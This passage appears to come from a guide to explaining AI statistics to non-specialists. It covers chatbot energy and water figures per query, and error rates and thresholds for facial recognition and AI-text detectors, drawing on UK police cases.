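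| 140 Wh, the assumption behind the "bottle" claim | 77 mL | 515 mL | 592 mL |
| 0.3 Wh, an estimate for GPT-4o | 0.17 mL | 1.1 mL | 1.3 mL |

The 0.3 Wh figure comes from Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use*. Only the energy figure changes between the rows, so anyone checking a water claim should first ask what energy figure it is based on. Almost nine-tenths of the water in every row evaporates at power stations.

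Location matters almost as much. The same GPT-3 reply consumes 7.6 mL of water in Texas and 47.5 mL in Washington State. Washington gets much of its electricity from dams, and the calculation counts evaporation from their reservoirs as part of the electricity's water use. Andy Masley, a blogger who argues that chatbots add little to anyone's environmental footprint, would exclude this evaporation. In a post about how the "bottle" claim arose, he points out that the water would evaporate whether or not a data centre bought the power, and estimates that without it the figure for Washington falls to about 5.5 mL. A defender of the calculation could reply that some of those reservoirs exist only because people wanted the electricity.

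Estimates of hydropower's water use vary widely depending on how much reservoir evaporation is attributed to electricity. Masanet reports that a kWh of American hydropower consumes 84 litres if all of the reservoir's evaporation is attributed to electricity, and 4.32 litres if only a share of the extra evaporation caused by the dam is. Li and colleagues take their off-site figures from a source that uses the first method. They nevertheless call their US average of 3.14 litres per kWh conservative, because a 2024 report from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory gives 4.35. A briefing can give the figure with and without reservoirs.

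None of these figures includes training. Li and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3 in an average US data centre would have consumed 5.4 million litres of water, but the amount per reply depends on how many replies the model produces in total. Divided among a billion replies, it comes to 5.4 mL each, and among a hundred billion, 0.05 mL.

### Google's five drops and Mistral's 45 millilitres

In July 2025 the French company Mistral reported that a reply from its assistant Le Chat consumed 45 mL of water, about 170 times Google's figure. The two companies counted different things, so the figures do not show that Le Chat uses 170 times as much water as Google's system.

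Google counted only the water that evaporates while cooling its data centres. Including the water used by power stations would make its figure roughly four times higher, as the table above shows. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) describes a life-cycle analysis, which also covers the manufacture of the servers. Its figure of 45 mL is for a reply of 400 tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces one at a time, whereas Google gives no length for its median prompt. Mistral AI did not break down its figure, so nobody outside the company can subtract the water used for manufacturing and by power stations.

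Elsworth and colleagues make the comparison anyway, describing five drops as orders of magnitude below earlier estimates of 45 to 50 mL. One of those estimates is Mistral's, and the other is the top of Li and colleagues' range, which is mostly water used at power stations. Some of the gap is probably real, since Google's energy figure is also far lower than the one Li and colleagues assumed for GPT-3, but the published numbers aren't enough to determine how much of it is.

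*Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, notes that Google's figure leaves out the water used by power stations. Shaolei Ren, an engineering professor at the University of California, Riverside, and a co-author of the Li paper, went further and accused Google of "hiding the critical information" (quoted from The Verge in Masley's *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*). That is a little unfair, because the body of Google's paper makes clear that the figure counts cooling water. But the abstract gives the five-drop figure without stating that limit, and most journalists read only the abstract.

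Another limit, which is easy to miss, is that Google's figure is a median. Half of Gemini's text prompts go to models that use at least as much energy as the median one, and a small number use much more. Google therefore chose the median as a better guide to a typical prompt. But multiplying it by the number of prompts underestimates the total, because this leaves out most of the energy that the heaviest prompts use.

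### Three figures and what happened to them

In 2019 Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated the emissions from several ways of developing language software. They found that neural architecture search, in which a computer tries out a very large number of designs to find the best, could emit 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. That is about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel. In *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues traced how the comparison spread. A co-author of the 2019 paper tweeted a table containing it, MIT Technology Review and Forbes picked it up, and the search came to be described as "training an AI model". The 2019 paper also included a training run that emitted 12 kilograms, about 24,000 times less than the search.

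The five-car slogan now understates emissions for the largest models. Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family, more than 40 times the 284 tonnes behind the slogan. Strubell is one of Luccioni's co-authors, and their account describes how other people misread the estimate but does not re-examine the estimate itself.

In 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. The researcher Alex de Vries then multiplied 0.3 Wh, the energy of one search according to a 2009 Google blog post, by ten. The result, 3 Wh, became the standard figure for a ChatGPT query. But Hennessy had no connection with the company that makes ChatGPT, and by "cost" he may have meant money, since the Reuters article was about a "billion-dollar search problem". Elsworth and colleagues instead say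 the 3 Wh figure was calculated from the specifications of the chips and the size of the model.

Luccioni's team looked at 100 news articles that came up in a search for "ChatGPT energy consumption" in April 2025. Of these, 53 gave the 3 Wh figure or the tenfold ratio, and only 5 called for transparency or caution. By then Epoch AI had estimated that a typical query used a tenth of the older 3 Wh estimate.

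In September 2024, Verma and Tan reported in the Washington Post article *A Bottle of Water Per Email* that GPT-4 consumed 519 mL of water to write a 100-word email, a figure they had worked out with researchers at Riverside. The article warned that the exact burden was "nearly impossible to quantify", but others repeated the number without the warning. Fortune's *How much water does AI use* used it to calculate that one such email a week would consume 27 litres a year. Crouse (2024), in *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle*, linked it to the paper by Li and colleagues, but that paper is about the older GPT-3 and says that a bottle covers 10 to 50 replies.

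The Post's figure was based on 140 Wh per email, which a reader who understands power and energy can test. Masley notes that GPT-4 ran on servers that drew about 10 kilowatts. At that rate, one short email would occupy an entire server for 50 seconds. But these servers answer many people at once and finish each reply in seconds.

Ren did not publish a method for the 140 Wh, so Masley has tried to infer one from remarks Ren made in a podcast. In his account, Ren started with a measurement of about 5 Wh for a model with 70 billion parameters. GPT-4 reportedly has 1.8 trillion, 26 times as many, so Ren multiplied the energy by 26 and got roughly 133 Wh. If that is what happened, the multiplication was too simple, because GPT-4 reportedly used only about 280 billion of its parameters at a time. The starting measurement may also have been 4 to 20 times too high for a commercial service. With these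 and two smaller corrections, Masley arrives at 0.5 to 2.6 Wh. The steps fit together well, but several depend on leaked details of GPT-4, and Masley picked the middle of a range where that made the numbers match.

In a July 2026 interview with the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Masley said that Ren no longer stands by the 2024 bottle-of-water estimate and that current models probably use about thirty times less water. Ren has told Masley that the estimate reflected the time and the assumptions behind it, and now suggests about 15 mL for an average reply, including water used at power stations. At US average rates, 15 mL corresponds to about 3.5 Wh, still more than ten times the estimates from Epoch AI and Google. Ren also remains more worried than Masley about AI's total water use.

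### The other end of the scale

These figures all describe short text exchanges, but people now use AI for much heavier work. In an April 2026 update to its assessment, the International Energy Agency (IEA) found that a simple text query typically uses less electricity than running a television for the same length of time. If simple AI queries replaced every conventional internet search in the world, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kWh) a year, under 1% of what data centres already use.

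Generating video, reasoning at length and carrying out many-step tasks as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a request that uses 0.3 Wh. A request using a thousand times as much would take 300 Wh, more than double the assumption behind the bottle claim, and would consume about 1.3 litres of water at US average rates. "A bottle of water" is therefore far too high an estimate for an email, but could be too low for an afternoon's work by a software agent.

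The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025, which would be around 3% of the world's electricity. AI accounts for only part of this, but consumption at AI-focused sites is growing fastest and rose by 50% in 2025. The energy needed for any given AI task, however, has been falling at least tenfold a year. With total use and energy per task both changing this quickly, an undated figure is close to useless. A per-query figure from 2024 may be a hundred times too high for the same task today, and may describe a kind of task that no longer uses much of the electricity.

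### Why a true figure can mislead a council

Suppose Aldwick's proposed data centre would draw a steady 50 megawatts, or 1.2 million kWh a day. At Google's figure of 0.24 Wh each, that is enough for 5 billion short questions a day, and at five drops of water each, they would use 1.3 million litres. If the operator instead ran tasks that each used a thousand times as much energy, the same computers would complete only 5 million a day, but the site would use about the same amount of electricity and cooling water. If engineers cut the energy per question to a tenth, the operator could answer ten times as many questions with the same electricity. The site's total use depends on the size of its power connection and how much of that capacity the operator uses, and neither can be worked out from the energy per question.

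The useful boundary also changes with the decision. For a national water policy, a figure that excludes power stations leaves out most of the consumption. Aldwick's councillors, though, have to decide about their own reservoir, and a figure that includes power stations may be less useful to them because the stations could be far away. Masley told Sentient Media that a data centre in Loudoun County, Virginia, might on a given day cause a coal plant in West Virginia to use water. Mandan's campus, however, would generate its own electricity from gas, so any water the generators needed would come from the area around the site.

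Average water use figures don't show peak demand, which matters most to a waterworks. Cooling towers evaporate more water in hot weather, when gardens and farms also need it, and Masanet found that studies of data centres rarely estimate the peak. The cooling design matters even more. Dry coolers, which blow outside air over sealed pipes, need almost no water after the first filling, but they have usually needed more electricity. That difference may shrink because newer AI computers can be cooled with liquid as warm as 45°C, and outside air can cool the liquid to that temperature in most climates.

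The "closed-loop" cooling systems that developers often promise can still consume water, though residents may reasonably hear the term as a promise to use none. The liquid that touches the computers can circulate in a sealed loop while a tower outside evaporates water to cool that loop. Filling the loops takes little water. For a very large site, with 100 megawatts of computers, Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water loops takes no more water than eight American homes use indoors in a year.

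Estimates for whole countries vary too. To show how much, Masanet worked out two totals for the United States in 2030, using essentially the same formula as Li and colleagues. The electricity figures come from the low and high scenarios of a single forecaster, the research institute EPRI. The other assumptions are the lowest and highest in the studies that Masanet reviewed:

| Assumption for 2030 | Low | High |
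|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the computers | 295 TWh | 612 TWh |
| Water on site, per kWh | 0.22 litres | 2.5 litres |
| Overhead factor | 1.04 | 1.75 |
| Water at power stations, per kWh | 1.11 litres | 7.6 litres |
| Total water consumption | about 0.4 trillion litres | about 9.7 trillion litres |

The totals differ by a factor of 24. The electricity forecasts account for a factor of two, and the assumptions about water per kWh account for a factor of about twelve. An analyst could reach these totals by choosing all the low values or all the high ones, but nobody published either total. The gap could be larger, because electricity forecasts in the wider literature differ by as much as a factor of five.

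A jury should not be told that every value between the low and high figures is equally likely. For power stations, the high figure appears to come from a 2025 study whose data go back, through two earlier reports, to 1995–2000, and the low figure leaves out hydropower. The low figure for on-site water assumes a large shift to advanced liquid cooling that may not happen by 2030. Jurors who know this can judge which end of the range seems more plausible, even if they can't do the calculation.

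Masanet reviewed 31 studies and drew up 14 questions that a non-specialist can ask about any of them. Five points from the review, reworded here for residents, would catch most of the problems in this section:

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Is this water taken in, or water that evaporates? | For American power stations, the first can be fourteen times the second. |
| Does it include power stations, and do they include dams? | Hydropower can count as 4 litres per kWh or as 84. |
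| Do the numbers fit this place, this year and this cooling design? | A national average says little about a site with dry coolers. |
| What is the range, and what happens on the hottest days? | A waterworks has to meet the peak. |
| Does the comparison match like with like? | An American home takes in 522 litres a day for indoor use, but most of that goes back down the drain. |

The last question tests for a very common mistake, which is to divide the water that a data centre evaporates by 522 litres and conclude that the site uses as much as so many thousand homes. Homes evaporate only a little of the water they take in, so the number of homes that would *consume* as much is far higher. This error makes the data centre's water use look smaller than it is. An opponent could make the opposite error by comparing the site's whole intake with what homes consume.

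### What people guess, and whether comparisons help

Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Action*, surveyed 77 chatbot users in spring 2025 and reported that 88.3% misjudged how much energy chatbots use. This figure is unreliable.

In one question, people were asked how the energy use of a ChatGPT query compares with that of a Google search. Of the 77 people, 37 said a query used five times as much, 25 said ten times, 6 said twice, and the other nine said "equal", "less" or "don't know". The first three groups total 68 people, or 88.3%, so the headline figure seems to count everyone who thought a chatbot used more. That includes the 25 who said ten times, even though Patkar and colleagues put the true ratio at nearly ten, assuming 0.04 Wh for a search and 0.3 to 0.4 Wh for a query. With Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for a query, the ratio would be six, and the 37 people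 who said five would be closest.

Respondents also estimated how many ChatGPT queries use as much energy as charging an iPhone 14, choosing from 20, 50, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Patkar and colleagues give 30 to 40 as the correct answer, which was not an option. Their answer implies that a full charge takes about 12 Wh. At Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt, that is enough for 50 prompts, which 19 people picked. Using the 0.10 Wh that Google calculated for the chips alone, it is enough for 120, and 20 people picked 100. Most respondents were within a factor of three of a defensible answer.

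The clearest mistake went the other way. Twenty-one people chose 1,000 or 10,000, which means they thought a query used far less energy than any estimate in this section. The survey had no option for people who believed a single query would drain a phone, so it could not detect that belief, which the bottle claim encourages. The sample was also far from typical, since about two-thirds of respondents worked in research, education or software. It remains unclear how well the general public estimates any of this.

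A better survey question would specify the task, the date and what the figure includes, and offer answers both above and below the correct one. Since the correct answer may change within months, it would also be wise to score people on whether they come within a factor of ten.

Writers often use everyday comparisons to explain such numbers. Google's comparison to nine seconds of television works well because both are amounts of electricity and readers can check the arithmetic: 0.24 Wh divided by 100 watts is just under nine seconds. The comparison to five drops of water is vivid but leaves out the water that power stations use. Very large numbers are harder to explain this way, because few people have a feel for 950 TWh or the whole United Kingdom's water. A share of something local, such as the town's spare water on a hot day, gives residents a scale they may already know and relates directly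 to their decision.

There is little evidence that comparisons improve understanding. Patkar and colleagues gave 11 people a chatbot that showed its estimated energy use in a unit of their choice, such as phone charges or minutes of running a fridge. Over five days, participants' average rating of their own awareness rose from 3.27 to 4.44 out of 5, although only nine answered on the last day. The chatbot had four other new features, including a switch to a low-energy mode, so we cannot tell whether the comparisons caused the improvement. The daily questions about energy may have raised awareness by themselves. The researchers did not test whether participants could estimate anything more accurately afterwards.

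Participants in the trial used the most powerful mode for a quarter of their prompts, and the team estimated that it accounted for 89% of the energy. An explanation of total use that described only a participant's typical prompt would have missed most of the energy they used.

### Should a briefing give a figure per question at all?

The case for correcting false beliefs about chatbot use is that people will otherwise reason from them. If interviews show that many residents think each question to a chatbot uses a bottle of water, some may refuse a useful tool for no environmental benefit, or feel they have done their part by avoiding it while changing nothing that matters more. Masley told the Carnegie Endowment that, to Masley's knowledge, no major researcher had found that individual chatbot use adds up to something worrying compared with the other ways people use energy and water. The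 IEA's figures for simple text queries support this. Correcting the belief also helps opponents of a data centre, because a developer can use one absurd number in their leaflet to discredit the whole campaign.

Critics have good grounds for resisting the figure too. It describes the part of the system that individuals control, where their choices matter least. Companies decide how many data centres to build, where to put them, how to cool them and whether to add AI to products whose users never asked for it. They also decide which figures to release. Luccioni and colleagues found that 84% of the text passing through one large platform in May 2025 came from models with neither published environmental data nor enough technical detail for outsiders to estimate it. By publishing one reassuring number about its least resource-intensive product, a company can shift the conversation from what it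 is building to whether people should feel guilty. Patkar's respondents seem to have recognised this. Of the 24 who suggested how to make chatbots more sustainable, 11 mentioned data centres or green energy, and only 3 wanted to restrict what people use AI for.

The two sides disagree more about which decision the public should be considering than about the facts. For a personal decision about using a chatbot, it is enough to say that a short text answer used roughly 0.2 to 0.4 Wh in 2025, not counting training. A council deciding on a data centre site needs that figure only to correct a belief that residents already hold. The next sentence should then give the site's total, because a reader who stops at "five drops" may well conclude that the data centre is harmless.

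### A model explanation for a local decision

The explanation below is for residents of Aldwick, and all its figures are invented. It gives the amount of water the site would take in, because the town is concerned about whether its waterworks can meet the demand.

> "The data centre would take between 1.2 and 1.8 million litres of water a day from the town's mains, averaged over a year. The amount depends on how many of its computers are running. On the hottest days it could take 4 million litres. In a hot spell, our waterworks have about 5 million litres a day to spare. About four-fifths of the water would evaporate, and the rest would go into the sewers. These figures come from the developer's design of October 2026, and the council's engineer has checked them. They do not include water used by power stations, which are in other districts. Dry cooling would take almost no water from the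 mains but would use about 10% more electricity. The council can require it as a condition of approval."

The council can test this explanation with two "what if" questions. Residents who understand it should be able to say that a more efficient chatbot would not necessarily reduce the water the site takes, but that switching to dry coolers would.

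## Explaining error rates of systems that classify people and documents

An error rate depends on which total the errors are divided by. In 2019 the Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, put the error rate of its facial recognition trials at 0.1%, while news reports put it at 81%. Both figures described the same six trials, but the police gave errors as a share of all the faces scanned, and the news reports gave them as a share of the alerts.

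### Why "99% accurate" says little

Suppose a police camera scans 100,000 people in a shopping street. Software compares each face with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police are looking for, and alerts officers when it finds a likely match. Twenty of the people scanned are on the watchlist. The software correctly flags 18 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, or about 100 people.

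| | On the watchlist | Not on the watchlist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 (correct alerts) | 100 (false alerts) | 118 |
| Not flagged | 2 (misses) | 99,880 (correctly ignored) | 99,882 |
| Total | 20 | 99,980 | 100,000 |

The table gives four different rates:

- The **base rate** is how common the thing looked for is among all cases checked, here 20 in 100,000.
- The **false-positive rate** is the share of innocent people whom the system flags, here 100 of 99,980, or 0.1%.
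- The **miss rate** is the share of wanted people whom it fails to flag, here 2 of 20, or 10%.
- The **share of alerts that are correct** is 18 of 118, or about 15%.

About 85% of the system's alerts are wrong, even though it flags only 1 in 1,000 innocent people. Innocent people outnumber wanted people by 5,000 to 1, so the system flags about 100 innocent people along with the 18 wanted people it finds.

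"Accuracy" usually means the share of decisions that are right. This system's accuracy is 99.9%, but a camera that never flagged anyone would score 99.98%, because it would be wrong only about the 20 wanted people. When the target is rare, accuracy mostly measures how many people the system correctly did not flag.

The rate a juror needs depends on the question. Someone who walks down the street every day will care about the false-positive rate. An officer deciding how to approach a flagged person needs to know the share of alerts that are correct, and a crime victim may care most about misses.

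### The British dispute over live facial recognition

Campaigners began with the share of alerts that were wrong. Big Brother Watch's *“Dangerous and inaccurate” police facial recognition exposed* (2018) reported that 98% of the Met's matches were wrong, as were 91% of those by South Wales Police. By then the Met's system had produced about a hundred alerts, nearly all of them at the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival.

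The 81% figure comes from *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019). The two University of Essex academics watched the last six of the Met's ten trials, in 2018 and 2019, and tracked what happened after 42 computer alerts. Officers in the control room dismissed 16 alerts as not credible. Police tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four, usually in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were the wrong person and eight were the right one.

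Reporters arrived at an error rate of 81% by counting every alert that had not been confirmed as correct as a mistake. Of the 42 alerts, eight were confirmed as correct and 14 as wrong, but nobody checked the identity of the other 20 people. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, wrote that the technology had made only eight matches correctly. Fussey and Murray warn in a footnote against reading their result this way. They could establish only that between 14 and 34 of the alerts were wrong, or 33% to 81%. The true figure is probably near the top of that range, since officers had compared the photographs before dismissing 16 of the 20 unchecked alerts.

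The Met calculated its 0.1% figure by dividing the number of wrong matches by the number of people whose faces the cameras had scanned, as a privacy advocate explained to Verdict. This is close to the false-positive rate, because almost everyone scanned was innocent. Passers-by can use it to estimate how likely the system is to flag them, but it is a poor guide to whether an alert is good grounds for stopping someone.

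Official figures have since changed so much that the old argument no longer applies to the Met. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reported 10 false alerts from more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, puts total alerts at 2,077. The campaigners' method, which divides false alerts by total alerts, now gives an error rate of about 0.5%.

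In a trial at London railway stations, the British Transport Police had scanned more than 330,000 faces by June 2026, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

| Deployments | Alerts | Wrong alerts | As a share of faces | As a share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, six trials, 2018–19 | 42 | 14 to 34 | 0.1% (the Met's figure) | 33% to 81% |
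| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Railway stations, to June 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

The last two rows appear to have the same false-positive rate, though the railway rate is based on only one false alert. The Met's cameras found about 69 people on its watchlist for every 100,000 faces, and the railway cameras found none. A campaigner could truthfully say that every railway alert was wrong, and the police could truthfully say that the cameras wrongly flagged one face in 330,000. A jury needs both numbers to see that the trial's main problem was that it found nobody on the watchlist. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reported that by September the railway cameras had scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000, still with one false match and no arrests.

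The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in calendar year 2025. The force says trained officers review every alert before anyone acts. That safeguard has a mixed record. In the early trials, most of the people officers stopped after a review had been misidentified. Of the 10 people falsely flagged in 2024–25, officers did not stop four and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

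None of these figures includes misses, which are wanted people who walk past unrecognised. Misses leave no record, so the police can't count them from ordinary deployments. Measuring how often they happen requires a test with volunteers whose faces are on the watchlist.

The 2,067 correct alerts led to only 962 arrests, partly because the watchlist includes people whom the police want to check on, such as sex offenders under court orders. In its response to the Met's report, Big Brother Watch (2025) objected mainly to the scanning of three million people. Readers cannot judge from an error rate whether scanning that many people is justified.

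### The same mistake with AI-written text

Software designed to detect AI-written text has a worse record. Workado, an American company, advertised its detector as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, alleged that independent testing had found the detector 53% accurate on general-purpose writing. Workado had said it developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but according to the FTC, its model worked effectively only on academic writing.

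The FTC finalized its order against Workado in August 2025. The company may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them, and it must keep that evidence. It also had to email eligible customers about the settlement and must send the FTC compliance reports for several years.

A detector with 53% accuracy on a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts does only slightly better than a coin toss, which would score about 50%. The accuracy figure doesn't show which mistakes the detector makes. It could be labeling nearly every human text as AI, or nearly every AI text as human. A school would want to know which, because the first kind of mistake could lead it to accuse students who did their own writing.

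Even if a detector really is 98% accurate, many of the essays it flags may not have been written by AI. Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, 50 of them written by AI, and the detector gets 2% of each kind wrong. It catches 49 of the AI essays and wrongly flags 19 of the 950 essays students wrote themselves. That means 19 of the 68 flagged essays, more than a quarter, come from students who did nothing wrong.

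OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was more candid about the detector it released in January 2023. It said the tool caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, the tool would flag 26 of those 100, along with 81 of the 900 written by people. OpenAI withdrew the tool that July because of its low accuracy.

An error rate that sounds negligible can still affect many people. Turnitin said its AI-writing detector wrongly flagged about 1% of human writing. Vanderbilt University had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin's software in 2022, so it calculated that about 750 of them could have been wrongly flagged, each a possible disciplinary case. Vanderbilt switched the detector off in August 2023.

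### Choosing a threshold

Face-matching software gives each pair of faces a similarity score. Someone has to choose a threshold, the minimum score that the software reports as a match. With a higher threshold, the software produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people.

A test for the British police shows the size of this trade-off. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of 401 volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff about 4,000 times in total. The laboratory compared the video with about 180,000 photographs, once with the volunteers' own pictures added and once without.

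| Threshold | Volunteers found when on the list | False alerts when not on it |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 48 |
| 50 | 92% | 21 |
| 55 | 89% | 7 |
| 60 | 87% | 2 |
| 63 | 83% | 0 |

Engineers can produce this table, but they have no special authority to choose a row. The right choice depends on how bad it is to stop an innocent person compared with letting a wanted one go, which is a good question for a jury. The answer may differ between a search for a missing child and a search for people with unpaid fines.

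The size of the watchlist also matters, because every extra photograph is another chance of a false match. At threshold 55, the laboratory expects one false alert per 5,700 faces with a list of 18,000 people, and one per 57,000 with a list of 1,800. It estimated both rates by scaling down from the seven false alerts in the table, which involved only three volunteers. A supplier who quotes "1 in 57,000" should therefore have to say how long the watchlist was and how many errors the figure is based on.

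The share of people the system finds also depends on where it is used. At the same threshold, it found 84% of volunteers on one day in Oxford Street and 93% on another day at Piccadilly Circus.

### What an average can hide

After a crime, British police also compare images of suspects, for example from a shop's camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec software for these searches. Here the false-positive rate is the share of searches that return a match even though the person in the image is not in the database.

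At a threshold of 0.8 the average false-positive rate was 2.7%. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the software found fewer of the people who were in the database:

| Group | False-positive rate at 0.8 | Correct match found at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone tested | 2.7% | 92% |
| White men | 0.0% | 91% |
| White women | 0.1% | 92% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 97% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99% |
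| Black women | 9.9% | 90% |

The average is fairly close to the rate for Asian women, but not to the rate for any other group. Breaking it down by ethnicity alone would also mislead, because the 5.5% rate for black people combines 0.4% for men with 9.9% for women. The average also depends on who is tested. About 42% of the laboratory's volunteers (168 of 401) were white, compared with about 82% of people in England and Wales, so a sample that resembled the population would have had a lower average.

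The people at risk from a false match are those whose photographs are in the database. The software usually confuses people of the same ethnicity and gender, so when police search for an unknown black woman, other black women are the most likely to become suspects by mistake.

Raising the threshold removed the unequal false matches in this test but introduced unequal misses. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month.

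It is hard to tell how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory, raising the cutoff score from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced correct matches by only 7 percentage points, which suggests that many of the lost leads were false. But the test used clear photographs, and blurred images from real crimes may score much lower even when the match is right. Someone would have to follow up a sample of the lost matches to find out.

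The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) leaves out what a jury would most need, the error rates for different groups. It says that at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. On differences between groups, it says only that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software is more likely to wrongly include some groups. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches about 99% or more only at thresholds of 0.8 and below. If the Home Office took its figure from those results, the police were using a setting at which at least one in ten searches for a black woman who was not in the database returned a false match.

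The data protection regulator, the ICO, had not known either, and its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier. The Home Office has bought replacement software that it says can run without significant differences between groups, and planned to begin operational tests in early 2026.

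The Met's live cameras use different software and produce so few false alerts that it is difficult to test them for bias. Eight of the 10 people falsely flagged in 2024–25 were black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Whether eight out of ten is surprising depends on whose faces were scanned. If half of the faces belonged to black people, chance alone would produce a result at least this lopsided about one time in 18. If three in ten did, it would happen about one time in 600. A watchlist with many black people on it could also produce the imbalance, even if the software were equally accurate with every face. So a jury would need to know the ethnic make-up of both the crowd and the watchlist before accepting either side's interpretation.

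### Do natural frequencies help?

The camera example used natural frequencies, which are risks stated as counts of cases instead of conditional percentages. With percentages, a reader has to combine a base rate of 0.02%, a hit rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

> share of alerts correct = (0.0002 × 0.9) ÷ (0.0002 × 0.9 + 0.9998 × 0.001) ≈ 0.15

With counts, the same calculation is 18 ÷ (18 + 100). The counts have to come from a single imagined crowd. "90 of every 100 wanted people and 1 of every 1,000 innocent people" also uses whole numbers, but it omits the base rate, so the reader still has to do the harder calculation.

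The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage tested the two formats in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995). Their participants solved 16% of problems correctly with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found a similar gain but much lower scores in a 2017 meta-analysis of 35 articles, where on average 4% of people answered correctly with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies.

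The count format made people about six times as likely to succeed, but three-quarters still failed. In a 2018 study of why, Patrick Weber, Karin Binder and Stefan Krauss found that many participants turned the counts back into percentages and then failed to solve the problem, perhaps because school had taught them to treat probability problems that way. Skill with numbers also matters. Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Hoffrage (2013) gave problems about medical tests to 81 doctors and 81 patients. The doctors did better, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for numeracy.

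Training people can improve their understanding more than changing the format of the numbers. Gigerenzer asked 160 gynaecologists how likely it was that a woman with a positive mammogram had breast cancer, with four answers to choose from. Only 21% chose the right one, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. After a session on turning percentages into natural frequencies, 87% chose correctly.

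An icon array shows the counts as a grid of small figures, with the flagged or affected ones in a different colour. The evidence that such pictures help is mixed. In the study of doctors and patients, adding a picture improved answers even for people who were already given natural frequencies. Luana Micallef, Pierre Dragicevic and Jean-Daniel Fekete (2012) tested six kinds of picture on a more varied group recruited online, and none of the pictures made answers more accurate. A follow-up suggested that pictures work better when the text beside them leaves out the numbers, possibly because people otherwise go straight to the numbers and ignore the picture.

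A grid of 100,000 faces would not fit on a page. A briefing could instead show the 118 alerts, with 18 of them coloured in, and include a caption saying that the camera correctly raised no alert for 99,880 other people. Without the caption, the picture would make the system look worse than it is.

These experiments mostly used medical problems and asked people to work out the answer themselves. Jurors don't have to do that, because the briefing can tell them that 18 of 118 alerts are correct. The low scores are a reason to give jurors the answer, but they don't show that three-quarters of a jury would misunderstand it. An organiser can use a prediction test to check whether jurors then use the figure sensibly when judging an AI system.

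### Which base rate?

An obvious objection is that the share of correct alerts depends on how many people in the imagined crowd are on the watchlist, and whoever writes the briefing chooses that number. With 500 people in 100,000 on the watchlist instead of 20, about 82% of alerts would be correct. A campaigner could choose the low number and a supplier the high one, and natural frequencies would make either choice look like a fact.

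The best protection is to show two base rates side by side and say where they come from. Suppose Aldwick's council is considering software that flags suspicious benefit claims. In tests it found 80% of false claims and wrongly flagged 5% of honest ones (all these figures are invented). The council handles 10,000 claims a year, but its officers disagree about how many are false:

| | If 1 claim in 100 is false | If 5 in 100 are false |
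|---|---|---|
| False claims found | 80 of 100 | 400 of 500 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 495 of 9,900 | 475 of 9,500 |
| Total flagged | 575 | 875 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 14% | 46% |

The share of correct flags more than triples, but the number of honest people flagged barely changes, because nearly all claimants are honest in both columns. A resident who mainly cares about honest people being flagged can therefore reach a view without settling how common fraud is. The council can also tell residents that half of this software's flags would be correct if about 6 claims in 100 were false.

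To replace the guess with a measurement, the council could fully investigate a random sample of claims, including ones the software did not flag. Investigating only the flagged claims would not reveal how many false ones it missed. The sample would also show whether the 80% and 5% hold for Aldwick's own claimants, which the table takes for granted. Until then, the briefing might say:

> "Out of 10,000 claims a year, we expect the software to flag between 575 and 875. Nearly 500 of those will be from honest people, whichever estimate of fraud is right. It will miss one false claim in five. We do not yet know whether it makes more mistakes with some groups of claimants than with others."

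## Explaining the reliability of systems that write and act

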